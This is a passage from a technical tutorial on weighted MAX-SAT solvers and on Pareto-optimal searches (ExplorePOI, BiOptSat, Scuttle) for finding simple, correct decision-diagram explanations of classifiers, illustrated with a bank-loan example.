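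The next run also fails. The earlier question about a single node already contained the reason, and the core, which we can call K, is

```
K = { ¬reach(2), ¬reach(3), match(1,good), match(1,debt), match(1,missed) }
```

For the auditor, K means that no single test can approve the good applicants and reject both those with too much debt and those with a missed payment. An explanation must either use another node or be wrong about at least one of the three groups. Eleven of the twenty applications are enough to prove this. Every clause in K is necessary, since a diagram can satisfy any four of the five. SAT solvers sometimes return cores with unnecessary clauses, so MAX-SAT solvers often spend some time removing them.

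The clauses in K have weights of 1, 1, 5, 3 and 3. Every diagram breaks at least one of them, and the smallest weight is 1, so the lower bound rises by 1, to 2. It can't rise by more, because a diagram might break only ¬reach(2).

The solver must now count this penalty only once. It splits the weight of every clause in K into a part of 1, which it has just used, and a remainder. The remainder is 4 for match(1,good), 2 for each of the clauses for debt and missed applicants, and 0 for the two node clauses. The parts of weight 1 add up to the number of clauses in K that a diagram breaks. The lower bound already includes the first broken clause, so only further ones should add to the penalty. OLL therefore builds a counter over K and adds a new soft clause of weight 1, "at most one clause in K is broken".

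The third run assumes the soft clauses with weight left, including the new one. To be right about every applicant and break at most one clause in K, a diagram would need to do the job with two nodes. Since this is impossible, the run returns another core, L:

```
L = { match(1,good), match(1,debt), match(1,missed), match(1,income),
      "at most one clause in K is broken" }
```

The smallest weight in L is 1, and the lower bound rises to 3. The solver again subtracts 1 from every weight in L and adds a counter. It also extends the old counter with "at most two clauses in K are broken", because a diagram that breaks three clauses in K must pay more than one that breaks two. The weights have changed as follows:

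| Soft clause | At the start | After ¬reach(1) | After K | After L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬reach(1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬reach(2), ¬reach(3) | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| match(1,good) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| match(1,debt), match(1,missed) | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |
| match(1,income) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| match(1,failed) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| at most one of K broken | | | 1 | 0 |
| at most two of K broken | | | | 1 |
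| at most one of L broken | | | | 1 |
| **Lower bound** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The fourth run succeeds. The diagram that tests A, B and C satisfies every clause in the last column that still has weight. The original soft clauses it violates have a total weight of 3, which equals the lower bound, so the diagram is optimal.

The rewriting never changes a diagram's total penalty. The two-node diagram on A and B had a penalty of 5 at the start. With the final weights, it breaks match(1,debt), which has a remaining weight of 1, and "at most one of L broken", which also has a weight of 1. Adding these to the lower bound of 3 gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

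Each counter in this search covers five clauses, whereas solution-improving search needs an inequality over all soft clauses. The small counters help when the best explanation breaks few soft clauses. If that explanation disagrees with the classifier on a hundred samples, the solver may have to find a long series of cores, and the counters grow and start to refer to one another. The plain version of the search also produces no diagram until its last run.

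### Alternating between cores and hitting sets

OLL adds new clauses after every core. MaxHS, which combines a SAT solver with an integer programming solver, leaves the original clauses unchanged and collects the cores in a separate list. *Revising the Implicit Hitting Set Solver MaxHS* (Justus, Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. Every solution must break at least one soft clause from every core, and a set that contains at least one soft clause from every core is called a hitting set. The integer programming solver finds the hitting set of least total weight for the cores in the list, and the SAT solver then checks whether some solution satisfies all soft clauses outside it. If so, that solution is optimal. Otherwise, the check yields a new core, and the loop repeats.

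On the loan example, one possible run is:

| Round | Soft clauses that may break | Cost | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | core {¬reach(1)} |
| 2 | ¬reach(1) | 1 | core K |
| 3 | ¬reach(1), ¬reach(2) | 2 | core of ¬reach(3) and the match clauses for good, debt, missed and income |
| 4 | ¬reach(1), ¬reach(3) | 2 | the same core with ¬reach(2) in place of ¬reach(3) |
| 5 | all three node clauses | 3 | the three-node diagram |

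The cost of a minimum-cost hitting set is a lower bound on the cost of every explanation, because hitting only some of the cores can't require a higher cost than hitting all of them. The bound does not rise in round 4 because, although the third core rules out a two-node diagram on nodes 1 and 2, the integer programming solver finds a hitting set of the same cost that uses node 3 instead. The SAT solver has to refute this possibility too.

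This division of labour suits uneven weights because it leaves the arithmetic to the integer programming solver and the structure of the diagram to the SAT solver. The integer program uses the original weights, so there is no need to split them. The weakness of this approach is that the list of cores may become very long before the minimum-weight hitting set corresponds to a real diagram. MaxHS reduces this risk by also giving the integer programming solver some of the formula's own clauses.

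Iser and Schreiber (2025) describe two further approaches in *Practical SAT Solving*. Integer programming can solve the entire problem, and branch-and-bound divides the search into cases, abandoning a case once its lower bound reaches the cost of the best known solution. Martins, Berg and colleagues (2023) found in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2023* that integer programming solvers were not competitive by themselves, although many MAX-SAT solvers run one for part of the available time.

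### Unequal weights and the order of the search

A core-guided solver can save work by assuming only the soft clauses above some weight at first and adding lighter ones later. For the loans, the five match clauses weigh at least 3 each, and the node clauses weigh only 1 each. A first run with just the match clauses returns a three-node diagram, since no smaller diagram is right about everybody. This diagram violates soft clauses with a total weight of 3. The solver then adds the node clauses and raises the lower bound on this weight to 3, which confirms that the diagram is optimal.

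Finding a good solution early also simplifies the rest of the search. Once the lower bound is 1 and the best known cost is 3, breaking any match clause would bring the cost to at least 1 + 3 = 4. No optimal diagram breaks one, so the solver can make all five match clauses hard. Each of the remaining node clauses is then a core by itself.

Nadel describes a faster variant that can miss the optimum. It groups soft clauses by weight, breaks as few as possible in the heaviest group, fixes that number, and moves on to the next group. Suppose an unused node has weight 4 instead of 1. The solver first satisfies match(1,failed), with weight 6, and then match(1,good), with weight 5. It then reaches the node clauses and needs only one node. The result is a single test, for example "approve everyone with a steady income", which is wrong about 6 applicants and breaks clauses with a total weight of 6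 + 4 = 10. Denying everybody would reduce that total to 5 + 4 = 9, but the solver ruled it out when it fixed the second group.

The variant replaces one large weighted inequality with several simple counts, so it finds good solutions quickly. Nadel's solver uses it only as a first phase. If time remains, the solver removes the fixed numbers and continues with ordinary solution-improving search from the best solution found so far.

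Weights can also cause numerical problems. Torfah and colleagues define them as real numbers, but Justus and colleagues require positive whole numbers, as many solvers do. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which diagram is best, so a user can convert fractions to whole numbers without rounding. For example, if each of 333 samples has a weight of 1/333 and each unused node has a weight of 0.02, multiplying by 16,650 gives weights of 50 per sample and 333 per unused node.

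Very large weights are best avoided. Justus and colleagues tested MaxHS on randomly generated problems, grouped by whether their weights added up to more than 2³², about 4.3 billion. Below this limit, their revised version with the commercial solver CPLEX made no errors. Above it, that version returned thousands of wrong results because CPLEX stores numbers with limited precision. A slower mode with exact arithmetic made no errors in either group. The airplane weights given earlier add up to less than 20,000, so an explanation problem should rarely come near the limit unless someone scales decimal weights carelessly.

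### Solvers that stop early

An exact solver may run out of time before it proves that a solution is optimal. Anytime solvers are designed to find a good solution quickly and keep improving it until the user stops them. They often reach the optimum but do not guarantee it.

Many MAX-SAT solvers combine SAT-based search with local search. In Nadel's description, local search starts with a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time, choosing the change that most increases the total weight of satisfied clauses. The weights in this total are temporary. They apply to hard clauses too, and the solver adjusts them whenever no single change helps. The solver uses the user's weights only to check whether a new solution is better than the best one so far.

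Even a small change to a decision diagram involves several variables. Redirecting one branch of a node switches off one edge variable and switches on another, and it may also change the match variables of many samples. Local search must therefore pass through assignments that don't describe a diagram, whereas a SAT solver makes all the forced changes at once. Nadel's solver exploits this by choosing which value the SAT solver tries first for each variable. Variables that can add to the penalty start with the value that adds nothing, and all others start with their value in the best solution so far, which keeps the search close to a valid diagram.

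The evidence from the MaxSAT Evaluation, a competition that has run almost every year since 2006, favours the combination. Its organisers give a solver the following score for each problem:

score = (cost of the best known solution + 1) / (cost of the solver's solution + 1)

A two-node loan diagram with a cost of 5, when the best known cost is 3, would score 4/6, or 0.67. On weighted problems in 2023, the winner combined local search with Nadel's solver and averaged 0.787 after 60 seconds and 0.898 after 300 seconds. The only entrant that used local search without a SAT solver averaged 0.297 and 0.313. The problems were deliberately hard, and no exact solver in the competition had found an optimum for any of them within 60 seconds. The score compares a solver's result only with the best known solution, which may be some way from the optimum.

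A user who stops the solver early still has an explanation that satisfies every hard clause, and its correctness and simplicity on the samples are known exactly. But another explanation may have greater weight, so this one is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal. For example, its diagram may contain a test that could be deleted without reducing correctness.

When a search stops before proving its diagram optimal, a lower bound on the cost limits how much better any other diagram could be. Suppose a search over the 333 airplane samples, with a weight of 1 per sample, ends with a diagram of cost 30 and a lower bound of 24. Any other permitted diagram can then lower the cost by at most 6. At the same simplicity, this means at most six more matching samples, or 0.018 in correctness, and many users would stop there. Solution-improving search provides no useful lower bound, and plain core-guided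 search provides a bound but no diagram. Loandra, another solver in the evaluation, runs core-guided search first and then improves a solution, which can give the user both. *Aperture*, by Nadel, Slonimski and Strichman, presents work in progress on a solver that delivers early solutions and also proves optimality if it has enough time.

### The leading solvers

The organisers skipped the evaluation in 2025. Berg (2026), in *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026*, called for entries to a twentieth edition, with results due at that summer's SAT conference. The 2024 edition therefore remains the reference point in much of the recent literature, including the paper by Justus and colleagues from July 2026. Its winners were:

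| Task | Weighted problems | Unweighted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one hour | CASHWMaxSAT | WMaxCDCL |
| Early stopping, 60 and 300 seconds | SPB-MaxSAT-c-FPS | SPB-MaxSAT-c-Band |

Explanation problems normally have unequal weights, so the weighted column matters most. *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that CASHWMaxSAT, a core-guided solver, took the top two places in its category, and attributes part of its speed to extracting several cores that share no clauses. SPB-MaxSAT-c-FPS combines a newer local search with Nadel's SAT-based solver, which came second on its own.

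The exact solvers are close to one another. Justus and colleagues ran several of them for up to an hour on each of 1,544 weighted problems from the evaluations of 2022 to 2024:

| Solver | Main method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CASHWMaxSAT | core-guided, with integer programming | 1,188 |
| MaxHS (2022 version) | hitting sets | 1,146 |
| MaxHS (revised, with CPLEX) | hitting sets | 1,145 |
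| UWrMaxSAT | core-guided, with integer programming | 1,137 |
| EvalMaxSAT | core-guided only | 1,126 |
| WMaxCDCL | branch-and-bound | 1,082 |
| MaxHS (revised, exact arithmetic) | hitting sets | 1,067 |

MaxHS did well for a solver whose main method dates from 2022 or earlier. It was absent from the recent evaluations because nobody maintained it and it uses CPLEX, which is not open source, and the rules require open source. Rankings also depend on the choice of problems. WMaxCDCL won the unweighted category in 2024, but it solved 1,118 of the 1,557 unweighted problems from all three years, while UWrMaxSAT solved 1,178.

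The leading solvers don't rely on one method either. *Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) notes that EvalMaxSAT's 2024 entry spent the first 400 seconds running the integer programming solver SCIP and the remaining 3,200 on its own search. According to results published by CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, UWrMaxSAT with SCIP came first in the soft-constraint category of a related 2026 competition for problems stated as inequalities instead of clauses, solving 179 of 208 problems.

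RC2 is older than most of these. The MaxSAT Evaluation (2020) lists it as the best exact solver for unweighted problems in 2019, two years before Torfah and colleagues published their experiments. Bonacina, Levy and Liberal (2026) have since compared OLL with a new core-guided algorithm, which did better on the industrial problems of 2024. They stress, however, that the best choice depends on the structure of the problem. Someone repeating the explanation method today can keep the encoding and try several solvers on it. Torfah and colleagues contributed 352 of their explanation problems to the evaluation in 2023, so solver developers can now test on them.

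### Checking a claimed optimum

Solvers are complicated programs, and some return wrong answers. When Justus and colleagues ran about 1.5 million tests with randomly generated problems, the 2022 version of MaxHS gave 31,458 wrong results on problems with small weights alone. The tests target unusual cases, so this count overstates the risk in ordinary use. On the benchmark problems, they found only one wrong result among all the solvers, and it came from very large weights. Paxian and Biere (2026) turned such failures into a public test suite in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*. The suite was mandatory in the 2024 evaluation, which helped cut the average failure rate by more than half.

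Testing a solver can't show that a particular answer is right. Anyone can evaluate the returned diagram and add up its weight, but showing that no other diagram has greater weight requires a proof. Some solvers write a proof log while they run, and a much simpler program can then check every step.

The loan example has a short proof. Three of the cores from the hitting-set search state that a diagram must break at least one clause from each. Written as inequalities, they are:

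```
reach(1)                                                    ≥ 1
reach(2) + err(good) + err(debt) + err(missed) + err(income) ≥ 1
reach(3) + err(good) + err(debt) + err(missed) + err(income) ≥ 1
```

Adding them gives

reach(1) + reach(2) + reach(3) + 2·(err(good) + err(debt) + err(missed) + err(income)) ≥ 3

Each of these errors counts at least 3 times in the cost instead of twice, so every diagram has a cost of at least 3. A complete log would also derive each of the three inequalities from the hard clauses, using learned clauses like the one about testing A. An auditor could give the bank the diagram, the formula and the log, and the bank could confirm that the diagram is optimal without trusting the solver.

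Proofs are harder to produce for MAX-SAT than for SAT because the log must also justify the counters and any step that simplified the formula. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026) added logging to MaxCDCL, the dominant branch-and-bound solver. They found that logging slowed the solver only to a limited extent, but that checking the logs remained a challenge. The SAT Competition, which tests plain SAT solvers, counts a problem as unsolved if the checker runs out of time.

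A valid proof shows only that the diagram is optimal for the formula as written. The checker will still accept the proof if the user mixed up the variables for used and unused nodes, or chose a debt cut-off that differs from the bank's.

### From the assignment back to a diagram

The solver returns a value for every variable, usually as a list of numbers in which −3 means that the third variable is false. The user needs a table that links these numbers to the names in the encoding. For the optimal loan diagram, the true test and edge variables may be:

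```
test(1,A)   edge(1,yes,2)         edge(1,no,deny)
test(2,B)   edge(2,yes,3)         edge(2,no,deny)
test(3,C)   edge(3,yes,approve)   edge(3,no,deny)
```

The user reads the explanation from the solver's assignment, starting at node 1. The one true test variable for that node gives its predicate, and the true edge variable for each outcome gives the next node or a label. The user repeats this for every node reached and ignores the other nodes, along with the extra variables from the Tseitin transformation and the solver's counters.

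The match variables at the root are all true here, so the diagram should agree with all twenty samples. Running the finished diagram on the samples and counting the agreements is still a useful check, because a mistake in the encoding would make that count differ from the number of true match variables.

Six assignments to the test and edge variables reach the optimal cost of 3, one for each order of the three tests. All six describe the same rule, and the solver returns whichever it finds first, so the auditor can't conclude from this diagram that the bank looks at income before debt. If the auditor wants a particular order, for instance one with the easiest question at the top, they can add a hard clause such as test(1,A) and run the solver again.

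## From the first explanation to the other best trade-offs

One run of the solver gives the auditor one Pareto-optimal diagram. To find the other best trade-offs, Torfah and colleagues use the ExplorePOI algorithm, which solves the same weighted MAX-SAT problem repeatedly, each time restricting the simplicity score to a different interval. It returns one diagram for every pair of scores that a Pareto-optimal diagram can have.

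### The regions around a known explanation

On a plot of correctness against simplicity, a Pareto-optimal diagram divides the plane into four regions. For the middle airplane diagram, with a correctness of 0.90 and a simplicity score of 0.89, they are:

| Region | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Correctness at least 0.90, simplicity at least 0.89 | No diagram with other scores, since it would dominate the middle one |
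| Correctness at most 0.90, simplicity at most 0.89 | Only diagrams that the middle one dominates |
| Correctness above 0.90, simplicity below 0.89 | Possibly other best trade-offs, such as 0.94 and 0.71 |
| Correctness below 0.90, simplicity above 0.89 | Possibly other best trade-offs, such as 0.61 and 0.95 |

Several diagrams may have exactly the same two scores. Torfah and colleagues treat them as interchangeable and keep one.

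The search therefore only has to cover the last two regions. Each new Pareto-optimal diagram divides its region in the same way, so the area left to search keeps shrinking.

### The algorithm line by line

ExplorePOI keeps a list of regions that it still has to search. With descriptive names in place of the paper's symbols, it reads:

```
 1  found := empty list
 2  todo := { (0, 1, 0) }
 3  while todo is not empty:
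 4      take an entry (low, high, floor) out of todo
 5      run the solver with low ≤ simplicity ≤ high
 6      if it returns a diagram with correctness c and simplicity e:
 7          if c > floor:
 8              add the diagram to found
 9              add (low, next value below e, c) to todo
10              add (next value above e, high, floor) to todo
11          else:
12              add (low, next value below e, floor) to todo
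13–15   (ends of the two conditions and the loop)
16  return found
```

Each entry in the list has a lowest and highest permitted simplicity and a floor, the correctness that a new diagram must exceed. Line 2 starts with the whole range of simplicity scores and a floor of 0, so the first run of line 5 solves the ordinary weighted MAX-SAT problem.

If the new diagram's correctness exceeds the floor, line 8 keeps it. Line 9 then adds the region of less simple diagrams with c as its floor, because a less simple diagram is only worth having if it is more correct than this one. Line 10 adds the region of simpler diagrams with the old floor. This region needs no upper limit on correctness, since a diagram that was simpler and at least as correct would have had a higher total, and the solver would have returned it instead.

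Line 12 deals with a diagram that is best within its interval but no more correct than a simpler one outside it. Suppose the auditor permits four nodes, with a reward of 1 per unused node. The first run returns the three-node diagram, which has 20 matches and one unused node. Line 9 then requires a diagram with no unused nodes and more than 20 matches. The solver receives only the limit on simplicity, not the minimum number of matches, so it returns a four-node diagram with a useless test and the same 20 matches, and line 7 rejects it.

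No diagram in the interval that is at least as simple as the rejected one can exceed the floor, because it would have had a higher total and the solver would have returned it instead. Line 12 therefore keeps only the part of the interval below e. If the solver finds no diagram, the algorithm adds nothing and moves on to the next entry.

A user can guide the search by choosing the next entry in line 4. A user who wants a more correct diagram takes the entry from line 9, and one who wants a simpler diagram takes the entry from line 10. The order of these choices does not affect the guarantees, so a user who stops early still has only Pareto-optimal diagrams.

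### Keeping the simplicity score within an interval

The soft clauses and their weights stay the same in every run. Additional hard clauses encode the interval by adding up the rewards for simplicity and comparing the sum with the two limits.

Torfah and colleagues scale the simplicity weights to sum to 1 and round them to two decimals. Each weight then becomes a whole number from 0 to 100, which fits into seven binary digits. Each node gets seven new variables, which hold the digits of its reward if the node is unused and are all false otherwise. Seven more hold the reward for the node's predicate.

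A binary adder sums these numbers digit by digit, as in addition on paper. Each digit of the sum has three inputs, the two digits above it and the carry from the column to the right. The digit is true if an odd number of these inputs are true, and a new carry arises if at least two are. Other clauses compare the result with a limit, starting from the highest digit. For example, 89 is 1011001 in binary and 71 is 1000111. The first two digits agree, and the third is 1 in 89 and 0 in 71, so 89 is larger. The comparisons in the paper's appendix are strict, but the interval should include both ends, so an implementation has to move each limit outwards by one.

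The size of this sum depends on the number of nodes and predicates, not on the number of samples. For the airplane monitor, it has 28 possible rewards, 7 for unused nodes and 21 for predicates. Limiting correctness would require adding up 333 match variables instead, which is why Torfah and colleagues restrict only simplicity.

The search is exact only for the rounded scores. Two diagrams whose simplicity differs by less than 0.01 may get the same score, and the search then drops the less correct one. Users with small whole-number weights can avoid this by adding up the weights directly.

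### The search on the loan example

With three nodes and a reward of 1 per unused node, simplicity can be 0, 1 or 2, leaving out the root's clause. The search takes three successful runs:

| Run | Unused nodes permitted | Diagram | Samples matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | A, B and C | 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | A, then B | 17 | 17 + 1 = 18 |
| 3 | 2 | deny everybody | 15 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

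The second run needs no adder, since the clause ¬reach(2) ∨ ¬reach(3) requires at least one unused node. This excludes the three-node diagram, and of the remaining two, the two-node diagram scores higher than the single node, 18 to 17. No weighting selects the two-node diagram when all three are allowed. For the third run, ¬reach(2) and ¬reach(3) both become hard clauses.

Four more entries in the list describe empty intervals, such as "fewer than zero unused nodes", and a program can discard them without running the solver.

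A different reward changes only the order in which the solver returns the diagrams, so the auditor no longer has to decide in advance whether a node is worth 2.4 or 2.6 samples. With a reward of 4 per unused node, the solver returns the single node first, then the two-node diagram, then the three-node diagram.

Like the diagram in the second row, diagrams that test A and C, or B and C, match 17 samples with two nodes. The search returns only one of these diagrams, so an auditor who receives "A, then B" should not conclude that debt matters less to the bank than a missed payment.

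### Why the result is complete

Torfah and colleagues prove that every diagram in the result is Pareto-optimal (soundness) and that the result contains one for every best trade-off (completeness).

For soundness, no diagram outside the interval may dominate the new one. A less simple diagram cannot dominate it, so only diagrams simpler than the interval allows need to be ruled out. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that a diagram that fails the test in line 7 is dominated, but it barely covers the diagrams that pass. These are not dominated because no diagram simpler than an interval allows is ever more correct than that interval's floor. This holds at the start, when no diagram is simpler than the interval allows, and lines 9, 10 and 12 preserve it. A diagram that exceeds the floor is therefore more correct than every diagram simpler than its interval allows.

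The search ends and finds every best trade-off, provided the solver proves each answer optimal. Any best trade-off not yet found lies in one of the intervals on the list and exceeds that interval's floor. When the solver returns another diagram from that interval, the algorithm discards only scores that are impossible or dominated, so the missing trade-off falls in one of the new intervals. Each successful run also removes at least one simplicity value from the list. With scores from 0 to 100, there can be at most 101 successful runs, so the search must end. If a run stops early with a good diagram that hasn't been proved optimal, the algorithm may discard a region that contains a better one.

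A third result, which Torfah and colleagues call universality, concerns users who prefer to combine the two scores into one number. If that number rises whenever one score rises and the other does not fall, the diagrams that the search returns always include one with the best possible value. The formula need not be a weighted sum. For example, an auditor who wants the simplest diagram with a correctness of at least 0.80 could use a weighted sum plus a large bonus for reaching 0.80. With a reward of 4 per unused node, the two-node diagram then has the best value. The user can choose such a formula after the search and change it without another run. Changing the weights of the predicates requires a new search, because it alters the simplicity score itself.

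In the experiments, the number of best trade-offs was small:

| Classifier | Samples | Best trade-offs | Points explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 338 | 4 | 20 |
| Theorem prover | 703 | 3 | 28 |
| Airplane monitor | 333 | 7 | 25 |
| Airplane monitor | 555 | 5 | 26 |
| Bank loan | 365 | 7 | 27 |
| Bank loan | 608 | 4 | 27 |

Seven diagrams are few enough to read side by side. For all three classifiers, the larger set of samples gave fewer trade-offs, so some of the trade-offs found with the smaller sets may have depended on the particular samples drawn.

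Much of the effort went into diagrams that line 7 rejected. A search that finds P trade-offs has at most P + 1 runs without a solution, so at least 10 of the 25 points for the smaller airplane set must have been dominated diagrams. The weights may be the cause. In the paper's appendix, one more matching sample outweighs any gain in simplicity, so each run returns the most correct diagram in its interval. Less simple diagrams in that interval are therefore no more correct, and the intervals from line 9 can only produce diagrams that are rejected. With such weights, a user could leave out line 9 without losing any trade-offs.

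### Why trying many weights is not enough

The number of diagrams is finite, so the weights can select only finitely many of them, and a user can find these systematically. The infinite number of weightings, which Torfah and colleagues give as an objection to trying many weights, is therefore not a serious obstacle by itself. The user takes two known diagrams, chooses the weight at which their totals are equal, and runs the solver. If the solver finds a diagram with a higher total, this new diagram lies between the two, and the user repeats the step with the new diagram and each of the original ones. Otherwise, no weight in between makes any other diagram the only optimum.

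In the loan example, the single node and the three-node diagram tie at a reward of 2.5, and one run at that reward shows that no diagram does better. The user has now covered every possible reward but still has not found the two-node diagram.

The stronger reason is that some best trade-offs, like this one, do not win under any weighting. In *From Single-Objective to Bi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability Solving*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2024) make this point against weighted sums in general and cite Malioutov and Meel's rule learner as an example. They add that a weighted sum gives the user no control over which best trade-off it finds. Torfah and colleagues also object that a single weighted score can miss explanations. This objection supports their method better than the fact that there are infinitely many weightings.

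### Solvers built for two objectives

ExplorePOI uses an ordinary MAX-SAT solver as a finished component. Researchers at the University of Helsinki have instead built the search for trade-offs into the solver. Their algorithm BiOptSat minimises two costs, which for an explanation could be its number of nodes and its number of errors:

1. Find the lowest possible value of the first cost.
2. Keep the first cost at this value and find the lowest possible value of the second. The result is Pareto-optimal.
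3. Require the second cost to be lower than in this result, and return to step 1. Stop when no solution is left.

On the loan example, the rounds are:

| Round | Errors permitted | Fewest nodes | Fewest errors with that many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | at most 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | at most 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | fewer than 0 | no solution | |

Every round of BiOptSat except the last finds a new best trade-off. Because the limit on errors only gets tighter, one SAT solver can run the whole search and keep the clauses it has learned. But the solver has to encode limits on both objectives, including the sum over all samples that Torfah and colleagues wanted to avoid.

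Jabs and colleagues describe six versions, which differ in how they carry out step 1. One uses solution-improving search, three raise a lower bound in different ways, and two start with cores and switch to solution-improving search later. BiOptSat can also list every Pareto-optimal solution instead of one per trade-off. The auditor would then see all three pairs of tests that match 17 samples.

Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-Based Bi-Objective Boolean Optimization*, compared an early version of BiOptSat with other methods on learning interpretable classification rules and on set covering, which means covering all elements of a set with subsets of low total weight. The 2024 paper added tests on choosing which software packages to upgrade and on problems derived from a MAX-SAT library. Jabs and colleagues conclude that BiOptSat outperformed its competitors and that its speed depended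 on the MAX-SAT method inside it. The rules in these tests describe data, so the results do not show how well BiOptSat would find decision diagrams for a classifier's answers.

*Scuttle* (Jabs, Berg and Järvisalo, 2026) presents a free program that contains BiOptSat and several algorithms for any number of objectives. Most of the others use a Pareto-dominance cut. After finding a solution, the solver adds a constraint that every further solution must be better than that one on at least one objective. For the two-node loan diagram, the cut is "fewer than 3 errors or fewer than 2 nodes".

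The algorithm P-minimal uses these cuts with a plain SAT solver. It might start with a node that approves everybody, which makes 15 errors, and use the solver to search for a diagram that dominates it. The solver could return the node that denies everybody, which makes 5 errors. Nothing dominates this node, so it is Pareto-optimal, and the search starts again among the diagrams that satisfy the cuts. A variant called lower-bounding search runs P-minimal within limits on every objective and loosens the limits step by step.

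ParetoIHS and MipPd are closer to ExplorePOI, because they also repeatedly optimise one fixed weighted sum. ParetoIHS solves each problem with hitting sets and MipPd with integer programming. Both add a cut after every optimum, whereas ExplorePOI changes the interval. The cuts remove all dominated solutions in advance, so each optimum is a new best trade-off. On the loan example, they too would find the two-node diagram after the three-node one.

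The tests of Scuttle used 320 problems with two to seven objectives and a limit of one hour:

| Algorithm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| P-minimal | 109 |
| MipPd | 96 |
| ParetoIHS | 92 |
| Lower-bounding search | 82 |
| BiOptSat | 66 |

BiOptSat accepts only the 120 problems with two objectives, so its figure is not comparable with the others. It solved 55% of those problems, and its older implementation solved 53. The totals for the other algorithms do not list two-objective problems separately, so it is unclear from them which algorithm is best for explanations.

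Scuttle also offers a preparatory step called core boosting, which runs a core-guided search on each objective separately. This gives a lower bound for each objective and narrows the range that the main search has to cover. Jabs and colleagues turn core boosting on by default for most algorithms but not for ParetoIHS, which it did not speed up.

For a user who wants one balanced explanation instead of the whole set, Scuttle can search for a leximax optimum, a solution whose worst penalty is as low as possible, with the next-worst penalty deciding ties. If each node in a loan diagram has a penalty of 2 and each error a penalty of 1, the larger of the node and error totals is 5 for the single node, 4 for the two-node diagram and 6 for the three-node diagram, so the two-node diagram is the leximax optimum. One of the two leximax algorithms solved 208 of the 320 problems, many more than any search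 for the full set. The result depends on how the user weights nodes against errors. With a penalty of 1 per node, the three-node diagram would be the optimum.

### Proving that no trade-off is missing

A user can check the scores of the returned diagrams by running them on the samples, but cannot tell from the diagrams alone whether the list is complete. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, made solvers output a proof that it is complete. To their knowledge, this is the first proof logging for optimisation with several objectives.

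Jabs and colleagues use VeriPB, a proof format whose statements are inequalities over variables with the values 0 and 1. VeriPB doesn't directly support several objectives, but a proof can define an order among solutions, a feature that comes from earlier work on problems with symmetries. They use the order "at least as good on every objective". A proof can then discard a solution if it shows that another one at least as good remains.

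For each solution that the solver finds, the log derives the Pareto-dominance cut. With the two-node loan diagram, which has 3 errors, this takes four steps:

1. Define one variable that is true exactly when a diagram has at least 3 errors, and another that is true exactly when it has at least 2 nodes.
2. Require that any solution for which both are true be this very diagram. This discards other solutions, but the two-node diagram is at least as good as all of them.
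3. Record the diagram as found, which excludes it from the rest of the proof.
4. Combine steps 2 and 3. At least one of the two variables must now be false, which is the cut.

The three best loan diagrams give three cuts:

```
fewer than 0 errors  or  fewer than 3 nodes
fewer than 3 errors  or  fewer than 2 nodes
fewer than 5 errors  or  fewer than 1 node
```

A diagram that satisfies all three would need either one node and at most 4 errors or two nodes and at most 2 errors. No such diagram exists, and the log contains a proof of this from the hard clauses. Jabs and colleagues prove that once a log reaches such a contradiction, its recorded solutions include one for every best trade-off. The checker does not confirm that the log declared the right order and never changed it, so the user has to verify this separately, which takes only a text search of the log.

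They tested the method on 300 problems with two to five objectives. Writing the log increased solving time by 14% to 29% on average, depending on the algorithm, and pushed at most three problems per algorithm past the one-hour limit. Checking the log took on average 19 to 48 times as long as solving with logging on. The work led to bug fixes in the SAT solver and the proof checker. Scuttle can write these logs for P-minimal, lower-bounding search and BiOptSat, but not for ParetoIHS or MipPd. The proofs cover one solution per trade-off, and proving that a solver has listed every Pareto-optimal solution remains future work.

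ExplorePOI writes no log of this kind, but a user can test its result in a similar way. The user adds one cut for each returned diagram to the hard clauses and runs a SAT solver to check whether any diagram is left. If none is left, and no returned diagram dominates another, the set is complete and every diagram in it is Pareto-optimal. Many SAT solvers can also output a proof that the clauses are unsatisfiable. The user must still trust the translation of the cuts into clauses, which the VeriPB logs also justify.

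## How long the search takes, and other ways to search

A user may get a first explanation within seconds or still have none after twenty minutes, depending on the classifier, the samples and the kind of solver. In their 2021 experiments, Torfah and colleagues ran the core-guided solver RC2 on a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory and allowed diagrams of up to seven nodes. Each run in the table below is one search for the best diagram within one interval of simplicity scores.

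| Classifier | Predicates | Samples | Shortest run | Median run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 6 | 338 | 0.8 s | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Theorem prover | 6 | 703 | 2.1 s | 3.6 s | 18.1 s |
| Airplane monitor | 3 | 333 | 1.7 s | 5.7 s | 388.5 s |
| Airplane monitor | 3 | 555 | 2.5 s | 11.2 s | 616.5 s |
| Bank loan | 4 | 365 | 1.9 s | 9.0 s | 387.6 s |
| Bank loan | 4 | 608 | 2.9 s | 18.0 s | 1,299.2 s |

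A typical run is short, but the longest took almost 22 minutes, 72 times the median for the same classifier and samples. The table does not list the first run separately, so it doesn't show how long a user who wants only an initial explanation would wait. Slow runs take up most of the time needed to find the whole set of trade-offs. If the median for the larger bank loan set was calculated over all 27 points that the search explored, the complete search took at least 26 minutes.

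When an interval contained no diagram, the solver detected this in under a second. Such an interval is empty because no combination of nodes and predicates adds up to a score inside it. This doesn't depend on the samples, so the solver can ignore most of the formula.

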